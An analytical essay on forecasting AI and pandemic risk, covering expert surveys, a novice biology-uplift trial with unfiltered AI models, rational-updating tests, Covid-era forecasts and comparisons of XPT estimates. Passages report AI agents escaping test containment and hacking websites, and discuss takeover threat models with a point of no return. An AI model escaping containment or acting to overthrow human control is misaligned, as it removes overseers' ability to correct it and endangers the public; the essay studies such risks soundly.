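Forecasters can only use the cruxes that someone has thought of. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way of finding better ones. They interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, and asked each for events that would substantially change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. They turned the answers into 75 questions with exact criteria. Eight forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds.

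The researchers compared some of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The best interview question asked whether AI systems would take away people's rights or property on a large scale, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for more than a year. On average, it was worth 3.6% of a perfect answer, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question, whatever its resolution date.

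The popular questions were an easy standard to beat, because users of forecasting sites choose questions that interest them, and nobody had selected these as warning signs of extinction. The comparison also rests on only eight people's predictions about their own future beliefs. Still, the interviews uncovered subjects that the websites had neglected, such as concrete harms caused by AI, and these mattered most to the superforecasters. The method is expensive, but a government could use a cheaper version to decide which tests and surveys to fund.

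### A trial with 153 novices

AI models had already beaten virologists on written questions, but one researcher explained in a note published by METR (2026) that it was unclear whether beginners could use AI to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. The researcher's team ran a trial with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience, and randomly gave half of them access to AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a trial in which participants worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. Three core tasks together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus used was harmless. Seventy-six participants could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and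 OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. If we compare the best-fitting version of each hypothesis, the result favours "no effect" over "AI doubles the success rate" by only 2.6 to 1, but over a fourfold increase by about 18 to 1. The trial is therefore much better evidence against a very large effect than against a doubling.

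The trial also showed signs of a small benefit from AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

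Before the results came out, 77 forecasters had predicted them for Parry and colleagues.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters spent a few minutes reading the results of one experiment, then gave new estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell by a third, from 0.3% to 0.2%, which is a larger proportional change than either side made in the AI debate.

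The forecasters had good reasons not to move further. The trial tested beginners using AI models from mid-2025, while the question was about 2028, when attackers might have more training and better AI. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in a repeat in 2030.

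Their estimates also became noticeably closer together. The evidence may not be the only reason, because the forecasters had seen each other's predictions as well as the results. Some may have moved towards the group only because they saw they were far from it. Showing half of them only the results would have separated the two effects.

A different experiment might have moved them the other way. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares the trial with another from the same month, in which novices worked on biological problems at a computer and were about four times as accurate with access to AI. The two results are compatible, since the computer-based experiment did not test practical skill. But a forecaster who heard about only one would be misled, so estimates may depend for a while on which experiment finishes first.

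### Scientists who came to oppose mirror bacteria

Some biologists changed their minds much more clearly, about mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules of life come in left- and right-handed forms, and living things on Earth use only one of the two. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but some biologists had hoped to, out of curiosity and because mirror molecules might be useful as medicines.

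In December 2024, Adamala and 37 other scientists argued in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerges that it would be safe. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules and might fail to respond to a mirror version. The viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack mirror bacteria. Some of the scientists had worked towards making mirror cells, and the group wrote that they had at first doubted that the danger was serious.

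They reached this view mostly by combining what different fields already knew, so studying existing evidence can change minds a great deal. The circumstances were more favourable than in the AI debate, because biologists who build cells and immunologists who study infection each had facts the others lacked, while the AI sceptics had already heard most of the concerned group's arguments. The key claims about mirror bacteria were also narrower. Researchers can test how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules without making anything alive, but there is no equivalent experiment on how a far more capable AI would behave.

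The scientists could also decide that the benefits were not worth the risk without agreeing whether the chance of a disaster was 1% or 30%. They published no probabilities from before and after their study, so nobody can calculate how far their estimates moved. The 38 signatories all agreed with the conclusion, and the list doesn't show how many others studied the question and remained unconvinced.

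### Do people who study a risk longer judge it better?

Many people think that the estimates of those who have spent years on a risk deserve extra weight. The argument has four steps:

1. People who study a risk for longer know more of the evidence and arguments.
2. Knowing more of them makes a person's estimate more accurate.
3. The people who have studied AI risk longest tend to give high estimates.
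4. High estimates are therefore more likely to be right.

The first step is hard to dispute, but the second is more doubtful, because experience improves judgement mainly when people find out that they were wrong. Weather forecasters get that feedback every day, but someone who has studied human extinction for 20 years has never had it. In the novice trial, the virologists knew the most about the laboratory work but overestimated the novices' success more than anyone else did. There were only 17 virologists, so their errors could be partly chance, but the result shows that detailed knowledge does not guarantee a good forecast, even in one's own field.

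The third step is true of the people in these studies, but the reason may be who becomes a specialist more than what specialists learn. People who already fear AI have a much stronger reason to work on AI safety than people who think the danger is imaginary. Specialists who decide the risk is low may also be more likely to leave. Suppose 100 researchers enter the field with no opinion, and the evidence persuades half of them that the risk is high and half that it is low. If 80% of the unworried half then leave, but only 20% of the worried half do, 40 worried specialists and ten unworried ones remain. Four out of five experts in the field are then worried, although the evidence persuaded only half of those who examined it.

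The average opinion in a field is weak evidence until someone has counted the people who never entered the field and those who left. The worried specialists may still be right. Doctors who study smoking are also more worried about it than most people, and their worry is justified.

Changes of opinion are better evidence, especially when they go against a person's interests. A biologist who gives up a promising project because it seems too dangerous did not choose the subject out of fear. For the same reason, an AI safety researcher who concludes that the danger is small, and that their own career matters less than they had thought, deserves particular attention. Outsiders still need to know how many people changed their minds in each direction, because people whose views change dramatically are more likely to write about it.

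The cleanest test would be to choose AI researchers at random, pay them to study the risk for several months, and compare their estimates with those of colleagues who spent the time on other work. The closest available substitute is the 2023 collaboration, which paid sceptics to study a danger they thought unlikely. After a median of 80 hours, their median estimate had risen by 0.02 percentage points. This is evidence against the idea that anyone who looks carefully at the arguments will become alarmed. But the organisers had chosen people with low estimates who could defend them well, so the result is only weak evidence of how someone without a settled opinion would respond.

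## Updating too late or too little

The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration barely changed their estimates, but that alone doesn't show that they updated too little. If evidence is six times as likely when a disaster is coming as when it isn't, it should multiply a person's odds of disaster by six, which raises an estimate from 10% to 40%. Evidence that is equally likely either way should leave the estimate at 10%, even if the evidence sounds alarming.

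In a hypothetical example, four health officials each put the chance of a serious epidemic at 10% when a hospital reports a group of cases. The report justifies 40% for anyone who hadn't already taken the news into account. Mia goes up to only 15%, so she has under-updated. Leo goes to 40%, but six weeks late. Ines goes to 40% the same day but takes no precautions until she is certain, so her forecast is right and her action is late. Omar is right to stay at 10%, because the hospital had phoned him with the news a week earlier and he had already raised his estimate from about 2%.

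Ines's mistake shows up only in her decisions, and Leo's only in the dates of his forecasts. Mia's is the hardest to prove, because people usually disagree about how much the evidence should change a forecast. Asking for conditional forecasts in advance helps. If Mia had said that such a report would raise her estimate to 40%, she would now have to explain why she stopped at 15%.

### A test that ignores the evidence

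In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) test whether people update rationally without needing to know what they learned. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the forecaster's probability, so it is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

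The proof takes one line of algebra. If a probability moves from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

A rational person's future probability q equals their present probability p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. No uncertainty remains when a question resolves, so the expected movement from start to finish is p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability.

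Someone who starts at 20% should expect total movement of 0.16. If the answer comes all at once, there is a 20% chance of a jump to 100%, which adds 0.64, and an 80% chance of a drop to zero, which adds 0.04. Weighted by those chances, the average is 0.16. If the estimate moves in two steps, first to 50% or zero and then to the answer, the average is still 0.16. Someone who starts at 1% should expect only 0.0099, nearly all of it from the 1% chance of a jump to 100%.

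A person who under-updates moves too little on average. Suppose the first piece of news should move someone from 20% to either 50% or 0%, but they move only halfway, to 35% or 10%, and then learn the answer. Their expected movement is 0.13 instead of 0.16.

But low movement in one person's record is never enough to reject rationality, as Augenblick and Rabin show. A forecaster might give a disaster a 20% chance by 2100, spread evenly over 78 years, and expect no warning. Each quiet year then lowers the estimate slightly. If the disaster never happens, the total movement is about 0.0005, a three-hundredth of the expected figure, even though the forecaster updated correctly. The rest of the expected movement comes from the histories where the disaster strikes and the estimate jumps to 100%.

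Large swings are more informative. A rational person's estimates have at most a 5% chance of moving 20 times as much as expected. For someone who starts at 1%, that is a total movement of about 0.2, which a leap from 1% to 50% exceeds. Even so, one such leap could be bad luck, and people tend to notice the forecasting histories that contain leaps.

The test also doesn't detect late updates. If Leo makes the right change six weeks late, his squared changes add up to the same total as if he had made it on time. Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone who misses a piece of evidence entirely can also pass, because their record looks the same as that of someone who never had access to it.

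When they applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, they found that forecasts moved, on average, about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) offers a possible explanation. In a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. A forecaster could therefore overreact to daily headlines and still change their estimate too little after a major result.

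We have too little data on catastrophic risks to use the test properly. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only when the total movement in a set of forecasts is at least 3. That would take about 19 resolved questions on which forecasters started at 20%, or about 300 on which they started at 1%. Asking 300 people about AI extinction wouldn't help, because they would all be forecasting the same event.

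### Carlsmith's argument about future worry

Each time a company releases a much better AI model, some people who were not worried about AI become worried. In the 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith argues that people who can see this coming should not wait for it. The argument has five premises:

1. A rational person's probability today is the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later.
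2. Much stronger AI systems will probably arrive.
3. When they do, this person will become much more worried about an AI catastrophe.
4. That worry will be a reasonable response to what they have seen.
5. The person is not counting on some other development, such as AI progress stalling, to reduce their worry by enough to balance the increase.

It follows that the person should be more worried now.

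Carlsmith illustrates this with GPT-6, which did not exist at the time. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if it is not, at 10%. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But if they imagine the scary model only vaguely, they might guess that it would raise their estimate only to 20%, and so say 18% today. They could lose money on a bet as a result. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. They expect to value it at $20 if GPT-6 is scary smart, so they would agree now to sell it for $30 in that case. If the model does turn out to be scary smart, they will value the ticket at $50 but have to sell it for $30.

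Carlsmith made this mistake with the six premises. The original 5% total and 65% chance of sufficiently advanced AI implied a risk of just under 8% once such AI was possible. On reflection, Carlsmith expected to be far more frightened than that figure would justify when facing machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, and so more than doubled the estimate.

The fourth premise is the easiest to attack. A person with a phobia of flying knows that they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane, but they would be foolish to raise their estimate in advance. Fear of a powerful AI model could be similar. Carlsmith accepts that this is a matter of judgement, but gives more weight to the later self, who will have seen much more. The same rule has to apply if the later self is calmer. The comparison with flying is imperfect because airlines have a long safety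 record showing that the passenger's fear is exaggerated, and there is no such record for AI that surpasses humans.

Another objection is that a rational person can sometimes expect to become more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10%. Someone who thinks powerful AI is likely, but probably safe, can likewise expect to worry more as it approaches. However, the rise is only two percentage points. A passenger who sees no sign and jumps to 50% can't have believed the original 10%.

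So the fifth premise matters as much as the fourth. A sceptic who expects most of the coming evidence to be reassuring, with a small chance of something terrible, has no reason to change their estimate today. Carlsmith thinks such a sceptic should expect to become less worried in most cases, and should be suspicious if each new model makes them more worried.

People can also take the numbers too seriously. Carlsmith imagines someone who puts the probability that the next president will be a potato at one in 10⁵⁰, then corrects it to one in 10⁴⁰. By the rule on expected beliefs, they should have been almost certain never to make such a large change, but they had simply picked one number carelessly and then picked another. Many tiny estimates of AI risk may have been picked just as carelessly. Carlsmith therefore advises people whose old estimate now looks far too low to say "oops" and adopt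 a better one, rather than raising it gradually to seem consistent.

Experts in the LEAP survey put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5% overall, and at 10% if progress up to 2030 is rapid. If progress is rapid and they then say 10%, they will have updated as they said they would. But if they say 30% and can point to no evidence beyond the rapid progress itself, they will have made the mistake that Carlsmith describes.

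### Warning signs that came true

Sceptics can also make the opposite mistake, by naming a warning sign and then ignoring it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago many of his colleagues would have called an AI takeover implausible without clear warnings first, such as AI agents escaping containment and hacking websites together, or AI solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Both have now happened, and Aaronson complains that some people name a new sign each time and promise to reconsider when that one arrives. The mathematical result also came earlier than experts expected. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI only a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040.

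A sceptic can sometimes reasonably replace the sign they said would change their mind. Carlsmith notes that a machine's success at something like chess can be weaker evidence about general intelligence than people had expected. A sceptic who says this should be able to explain what the machine lacks and why the old test did not detect it, and should also lower their confidence in their ability to choose tests. If someone has named three signs and dismissed each one when it appeared, a listener learns little from the fourth about what would change that person's mind.

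### Nine months of AI progress

In April and May 2026, the eighth wave of LEAP repeated a question from the panel's first survey in the summer of 2025. Panelists used the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale to rate how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is comparable to agriculture, and level 10 to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part both times.

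| Mean expected level by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rational forecaster would not usually move much more than a fifth of a level in nine months, even when progress is fast. Augenblick and Rabin show that for a quantity like this, the expected squared movement equals the expected fall in variance. On average, the experts gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which implies a standard deviation of a little over one level. If the remaining information arrives evenly until 2040, nine months should remove about 5% of the variance, which makes a typical shift about a quarter of a level. The experts moved slightly less than that and the superforecasters somewhat more.

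This benchmark is rough, and anyone who thinks those nine months brought far more news than usual will expect a bigger shift. But the institute reports that 15% of participants raised their answers by more than a full level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. Those participants alone bring the average squared change to at least 0.26, about four times the benchmark. People who watched the same events changed their answers in opposite directions, so some of the movement was probably noise.

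Forecasts for a nearer date give better evidence of under-updating. The panel forecast the length of software tasks that the best AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

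One early release could be chance, but forecasters had already underestimated AI on the 2022 benchmark questions and again over the following years, which makes this look like a fault in their forecasting. A rational forecaster can be wrong many times, but other people shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the errors.

### Patel and Erdil

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind about AI much more than the typical panelist. In an earlier interview on the Limitless Podcast, he gave artificial general intelligence a 60% chance by 2040, and earlier in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, Patel (2026) predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and at least match the best experts in every field by 2030.

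Patel's main reason was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks this kind of ability suits AI research even better, because developers mostly want methods that work and can test each one, while mathematicians also want new concepts and theories. Direct evidence also came from work at Anthropic. METR had concluded that the company was progressing on well-specified tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI, and Anthropic had reported that its Claude models were leading more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

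In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that many people who changed their minds that month seemed to be "fixing their failure to update previously", and that they should have done so months earlier. Leo made this mistake, but it is hard to show that Patel did. The companies published their figures in September, METR's report came out on 5 November, and Patel describes a change of view over the preceding three months. Two years earlier, Patel had asked Anthropic's chief executive why models that knew so much made no discoveries by connecting ideas from different fields. When the models began to do that, Patel treated it as important evidence, as someone who names a missing ability in advance should. He was also selective about what he changed his mind on, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he still rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6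 could automate all white-collar work.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, looked at much the same evidence and expects a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (27 November 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI progress will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

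Erdil disagrees because a rapid explosion requires AI systems to keep making AI research more efficient with a fixed supply of computing power and data, many times over, before the gains run out. Solved mathematical problems are strong evidence that AI can do difficult, well-specified work, but weak evidence that this feedback would continue for so long. Someone who mainly doubts the feedback can therefore reasonably change their estimate only a little after a year of mathematical breakthroughs.

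Erdil has also changed his estimate. An earlier interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, while his median of 2040 for full automation is only 14 years away, though artificial general intelligence and full automation are not quite the same thing. Short-term accuracy doesn't show which of the two camps to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well on questions about 2025.

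The next year may not settle much either. Suppose Kokotajlo gives an explosion in 2027 a 50% chance and Erdil gives it 10%. A year without one would favour Erdil by 90% to 50%, or 1.8 to 1. Someone who had given their views equal weight would then give Erdil's 64%, and both forecasters could reasonably keep most of their views. An explosion would favour Kokotajlo by five to one, but that evidence might come too late for the forecast to be useful.

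### January to March 2020

Covid allows a better test because several groups made dated forecasts that could be checked within weeks. Good Judgment Open (2020), a public forecasting site, asked how many cases the World Health Organization (WHO) would have reported by 20 March. The company that runs the site asked its superforecasters the same question.

| Date in 2020 | Official count or statement | Superforecasters' chance of more than 200,000 cases |
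|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 2,798 cases | |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency | |
| 20 February | WHO rates the global risk as high | 3% |
| 28 February | WHO raises the global risk to very high | |
| Early March | | 4% or less |
| 12–13 March | 125,288 cases on 12 March, the day after WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic | 13% |
| 19 March | More than 200,000 cases | resolved |

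The 3% forecast was not necessarily a mistake, since events given a 3% chance should happen about one time in 33. The superforecasters' failure to revise it is more suspicious. According to the Winton Centre's *New blog*, they saw no reason to change their minds two weeks later. Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020) reports that in early March they were up to 96% sure that the count would end up between 100,000 and 200,000.

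On 13 March, the superforecasters' 13% chance that the world total would reach 200,000 cases by the 20th looks like too small an update. The total was 125,288 on the 12th, so it had to double about every 12 days to reach 200,000 in time. Since 27 January it had doubled every eight days on average, and that pace would have produced about 246,000. The superforecasters had a reason to expect slower growth, since China, which had most of the cases, had nearly stopped its outbreak. But this also meant that the slow growth of the world total in late February had concealed fast growth outside China.

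The movement test couldn't have shown this. The probability went from 3% to 13%, then to 100% when the event happened, so the squared changes add up to 0.77, compared with an expected 0.03. A rational forecaster would move that much less than 4% of the time, but that mostly restates the fact that an event given a 3% chance happened, and people remember this question because the forecasters got it wrong.

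Specialists made similar mistakes. In a survey that March, epidemiological experts predicted an average of 20,000 US cases by a date later that month, and the count reached 122,653. *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts*, which compares them with those of an amateur forecasting community, notes that only three of the 18 experts had that figure inside their 80% range. This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems, because the surprise was partly about how quickly testing expanded, and errors on a single question tend to go in the same direction. Specialists soon did better on the larger question of how many people would die. McAndrew and Reich (2020) found that in March and April, specialists in modelling infectious disease expected 150,000 to 250,000 US deaths by the end of the year and thought almost a million plausible. The official count was about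 350,000.

Economic forecasts moved in the right direction but not far enough. Good Judgment's *Will Coronavirus Cause a US Recession in 2020?* (2020) reports that the superforecasters' probability of a US recession rose from 18% in January to 36% in March. Economists later dated the recession's start to February.

Nobody can score the official statements in the same way, because they used terms like "high" and "very high" instead of probabilities. In February, US health officials were still telling the public that the immediate risk was low. That was true for an average American at the time, but people also needed to know how likely the risk was to stay low.

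### Acting late on a good forecast

Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) argues that many journalists and officials went wrong mainly by treating "probably not" as "no" and waiting for proof, rather than by forecasting badly. The pandemic was hard to predict in mid-February, and the best forecasters and the stock market both missed it. But with Wuhan already under lockdown, no journalist or official could sensibly have put the risk of a global disaster below about 10%, which was enough to justify preparing.

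The journalist Kelsey Piper avoided this. In early February Piper wrote that the virus probably wouldn't become a nightmare pandemic but might, and soon afterwards urged readers to stock up on essentials. Piper's prediction was wrong, but the advice was right because it depended only on the risk being large enough to prepare for.

Waiting is dangerous in an epidemic because cases grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, they multiply by 2^(d/3) in d days, so an outbreak of 1,000 cases grows to 16,000 in 12 days. Official statistics also lag behind infections. If a case appears in them ten days after infection, the true number of infections is already about ten times the reported number.

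Suppose cases double every three days and the final harm is proportional to the number of cases when precautions begin. Let H be the harm from the outbreak if precautions begin today, and suppose the precautions themselves do the same amount of harm. If the outbreak is real, officials will have to take precautions sooner or later, so waiting avoids the harm from precautions only if the alarm is false. If p is the chance that the outbreak is real, waiting d days avoids (1 − p)H of harm on average and adds pH(2^(d/3) − 1). As a rough rule, acting now is better if p is greater than 1/2^(d/3).

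| Days until officials can be sure | Growth in cases | Act now if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 times | 50% |
| 6 | 4 times | 25% |
| 9 | 8 times | 12.5% |
| 12 | 16 times | 6.25% |

If certainty is three days away, officials can wait for it unless the outbreak is more likely than not. If certainty is 12 days away, a 10% risk is enough to justify acting now. The thresholds rise if the precautions cost more than H, and a national lockdown may cost far more than screening travellers or buying masks. A government can therefore take the cheap measures long before the expensive ones.

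### False alarms and overreaction

A government that acts when the estimated probability is 10% will raise a false alarm nine times out of ten. With the same figures, nine false alarms do 9H of harm, and acting 12 days early in the tenth case prevents 15H, so the policy is worthwhile. But repeated false alarms may make people less willing to cooperate. If they halve public cooperation in the real emergency, the policy prevents only 7.5H of harm, which is less than the 9H it causes.

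False alarms are also hard to identify. In 2014 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned about Ebola and quoted an official projection of a million cases by the end of the year. There were about 30,000. Slate Star Codex does not count this as a failure, partly because warnings like Tufekci's may have helped to contain the outbreak, and partly because she claimed only that the danger was serious enough to prepare for. She gave similar advice about Covid in February 2020. This defence is fair, but it would excuse any warning given without a probability. If someone gives each of 30 epidemics a 10% chance of becoming serious and none does, they were probably too worried, because that would happen only about 4% of the time if the 10% were right.

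People can overreact to AI news as well. Mowshowitz thought the changes of November 2026 were in the right direction, but worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than just a serious possibility. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it has no fallback should the crucial events come later. A laboratory that drops all research that wouldn't produce results until after 2027 would make the second mistake.

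### The chance to correct course

In a natural pandemic, the danger usually becomes visible before most of the harm occurs. People can learn from the first thousand cases what is coming, and each later week they get better information about how the disease spreads. Governments that reacted late to Covid still saved many lives. An attacker who released an engineered virus in several cities at once would shorten this warning period, but most of the eventual victims would still be uninfected when doctors noticed the first cases.

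AI might produce similar warnings. For example, an agent that breaks out of a test environment and hacks a website does limited damage, and developers can shut it down and study what went wrong. But Carlsmith thinks some dangers could look fairly harmless until just before they become severe. Mowshowitz distinguishes the moment when AI is visibly in charge from the point of no return, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. If the point of no return comes first, people will get the clearest evidence of the danger too late to act on it.

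The risk of waiting is then the chance of passing that point during the wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows development. Spread evenly over the year, that is about a 10% chance in any three months. Erdil's forecast of 20% before 2029, for the somewhat lower bar of outperforming every human expert, is under 3% in three months. A three-month delay in adopting safeguards is therefore several times as dangerous on Christiano's forecast as on Erdil's, although on either forecast the delay does harm only if such systems prove hard to control.

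If the danger is small, a pause in AI development would do a lot of harm by delaying medicines and other benefits. It would also be harder to judge afterwards than a false alarm about a virus, when health officials can count the cases after a few weeks and lift the restrictions. If a year's pause passes without incident, sceptics will say it was unnecessary and supporters will say it worked. Governments can reduce this problem by deciding before the pause which test results would justify ending it.

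## Comparing the two risks on equal terms

A comparison between AI and pandemic risk is fair only if the two figures differ in nothing but the hazard. Published figures rarely meet that standard, because researchers chose their thresholds, dates and participants for other purposes. Six steps remove most of the mismatches:

1. Match the threshold of harm.
2. Match the period.
3. Match the assumptions about policy and the speed of AI progress.
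4. Take both figures from the same people.
5. Check that they answered under the same conditions and in the same format.
6. Choose one counting rule for disasters that involve both AI and a pathogen.

### The cost of skipping a step

The threshold comes first because it determines which event the other steps are about. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the estimated chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities is 21.5% over five years, where catastrophic means a million deaths or $100 billion of damage. The XPT superforecasters put the chance of a pandemic catastrophe at 1.8% (1% for natural pathogens plus 0.8% for engineered ones), but their threshold was about 800 million deaths. Comparing the two percentages without adjusting for this difference makes AI look 12 times as dangerous. In Madhav and colleagues' simulation, a pandemic with more than a million deaths has a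 6.3% chance of starting in any year, or about 28% over five years. At that death toll, pandemics look more likely than any single AI risk in the survey.

Comparing forecasts for different periods can also reverse a ranking. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters gave AI a 0.73% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2050 and a 2.13% chance by 2100. Someone who compares the 2050 figure for AI with the 2100 figure for pathogens will conclude that a pandemic catastrophe is two and a half times as likely, though the same forecasters thought an AI catastrophe slightly more likely by 2100. Assuming a constant annual risk sometimes works for converting between periods. It turns the 2050 figure for AI into 2.0% by 2100, close to the superforecasters' own 2.13%. But it turns their 2030 figure of 0.01% into 0.1% by 2100, about a twentieth of what they forecast.

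Assumptions about AI progress are easier to overlook. LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid. Comparing that with a pandemic forecast that doesn't assume rapid progress sets a bad case for one risk against an average case for the other. Rapid progress could also make pandemics more likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, experts put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic five times higher if AI matched a top team of virologists.

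A reader who has only scenario forecasts can estimate the overall risk by weighting each forecast by the probability of its scenario. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, experts gave rapid progress by 2030 about 23% and slow progress about 28%. If the risk is 10% in the rapid scenario, 2% in the slow one and somewhere between for the remaining 49%, the overall risk is between 3.8% and 7.8%. The experts' own overall estimate of 5% is within that range. The weights are doubtful because, as a commenter on the announcement objected, panelists predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario, not how likely the scenario was. Someone certain that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario and someone who thinks that share only slightly more likely than not would both answer 30%.

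Policy assumptions matter just as much. When Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to assume practical precautions, they still gave five of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm, including cyberattacks and weapons, unemployment and inequality, and the concentration of power. The XPT specified no policies, and Williams acknowledges that participants had to make their own assumptions. Two forecasters who agree about viruses could give different figures because only one expects governments to make DNA companies screen their orders. Williams suggests asking for separate forecasts under different policies.

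Comparing one group's estimate for AI with another group's estimate for pandemics can make either risk look larger. The experts' 12% for an AI catastrophe is nearly seven times the superforecasters' 1.8% for pandemics, while the superforecasters' 2.13% for AI is only about half the experts' 3.85% for pandemics. All four figures come from one tournament and use the same threshold and end date.

The format of the question can matter even more. The public's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when the format changed. If an AI figure came from one format and a pandemic figure from the other, the difference between them would mostly be due to the format.

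### Applying the steps to the XPT

The pathogen figures below add the medians for natural and engineered pathogens.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, pathogens | 1.8% | 3.85% |
| Catastrophe, AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI ÷ pathogens | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Extinction, pathogens | 0.012% | 1.01% |
| Extinction, AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI ÷ pathogens | 32 | 3.0 |

The AI and pathogen estimates use the same thresholds and dates. Largely the same superforecasters judged both risks, but among the experts, AI specialists judged AI and biorisk specialists judged pathogens. This difference doesn't seem to explain why AI is rated the greater risk, because Williams reports that every group in the tournament, including all the experts taken together, thought pathogens less likely than AI or nuclear war to cause a catastrophe or extinction.

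Relative to pandemics, the experts are more worried about AI than the superforecasters are if the question is about catastrophe. If it is about extinction, the superforecasters are more worried about AI, by a wide margin. The reversal comes from their views about how a catastrophe ends. The ratio for extinction equals the ratio for catastrophe multiplied by

(chance that an AI catastrophe ends in extinction) / (chance that a pandemic catastrophe does).

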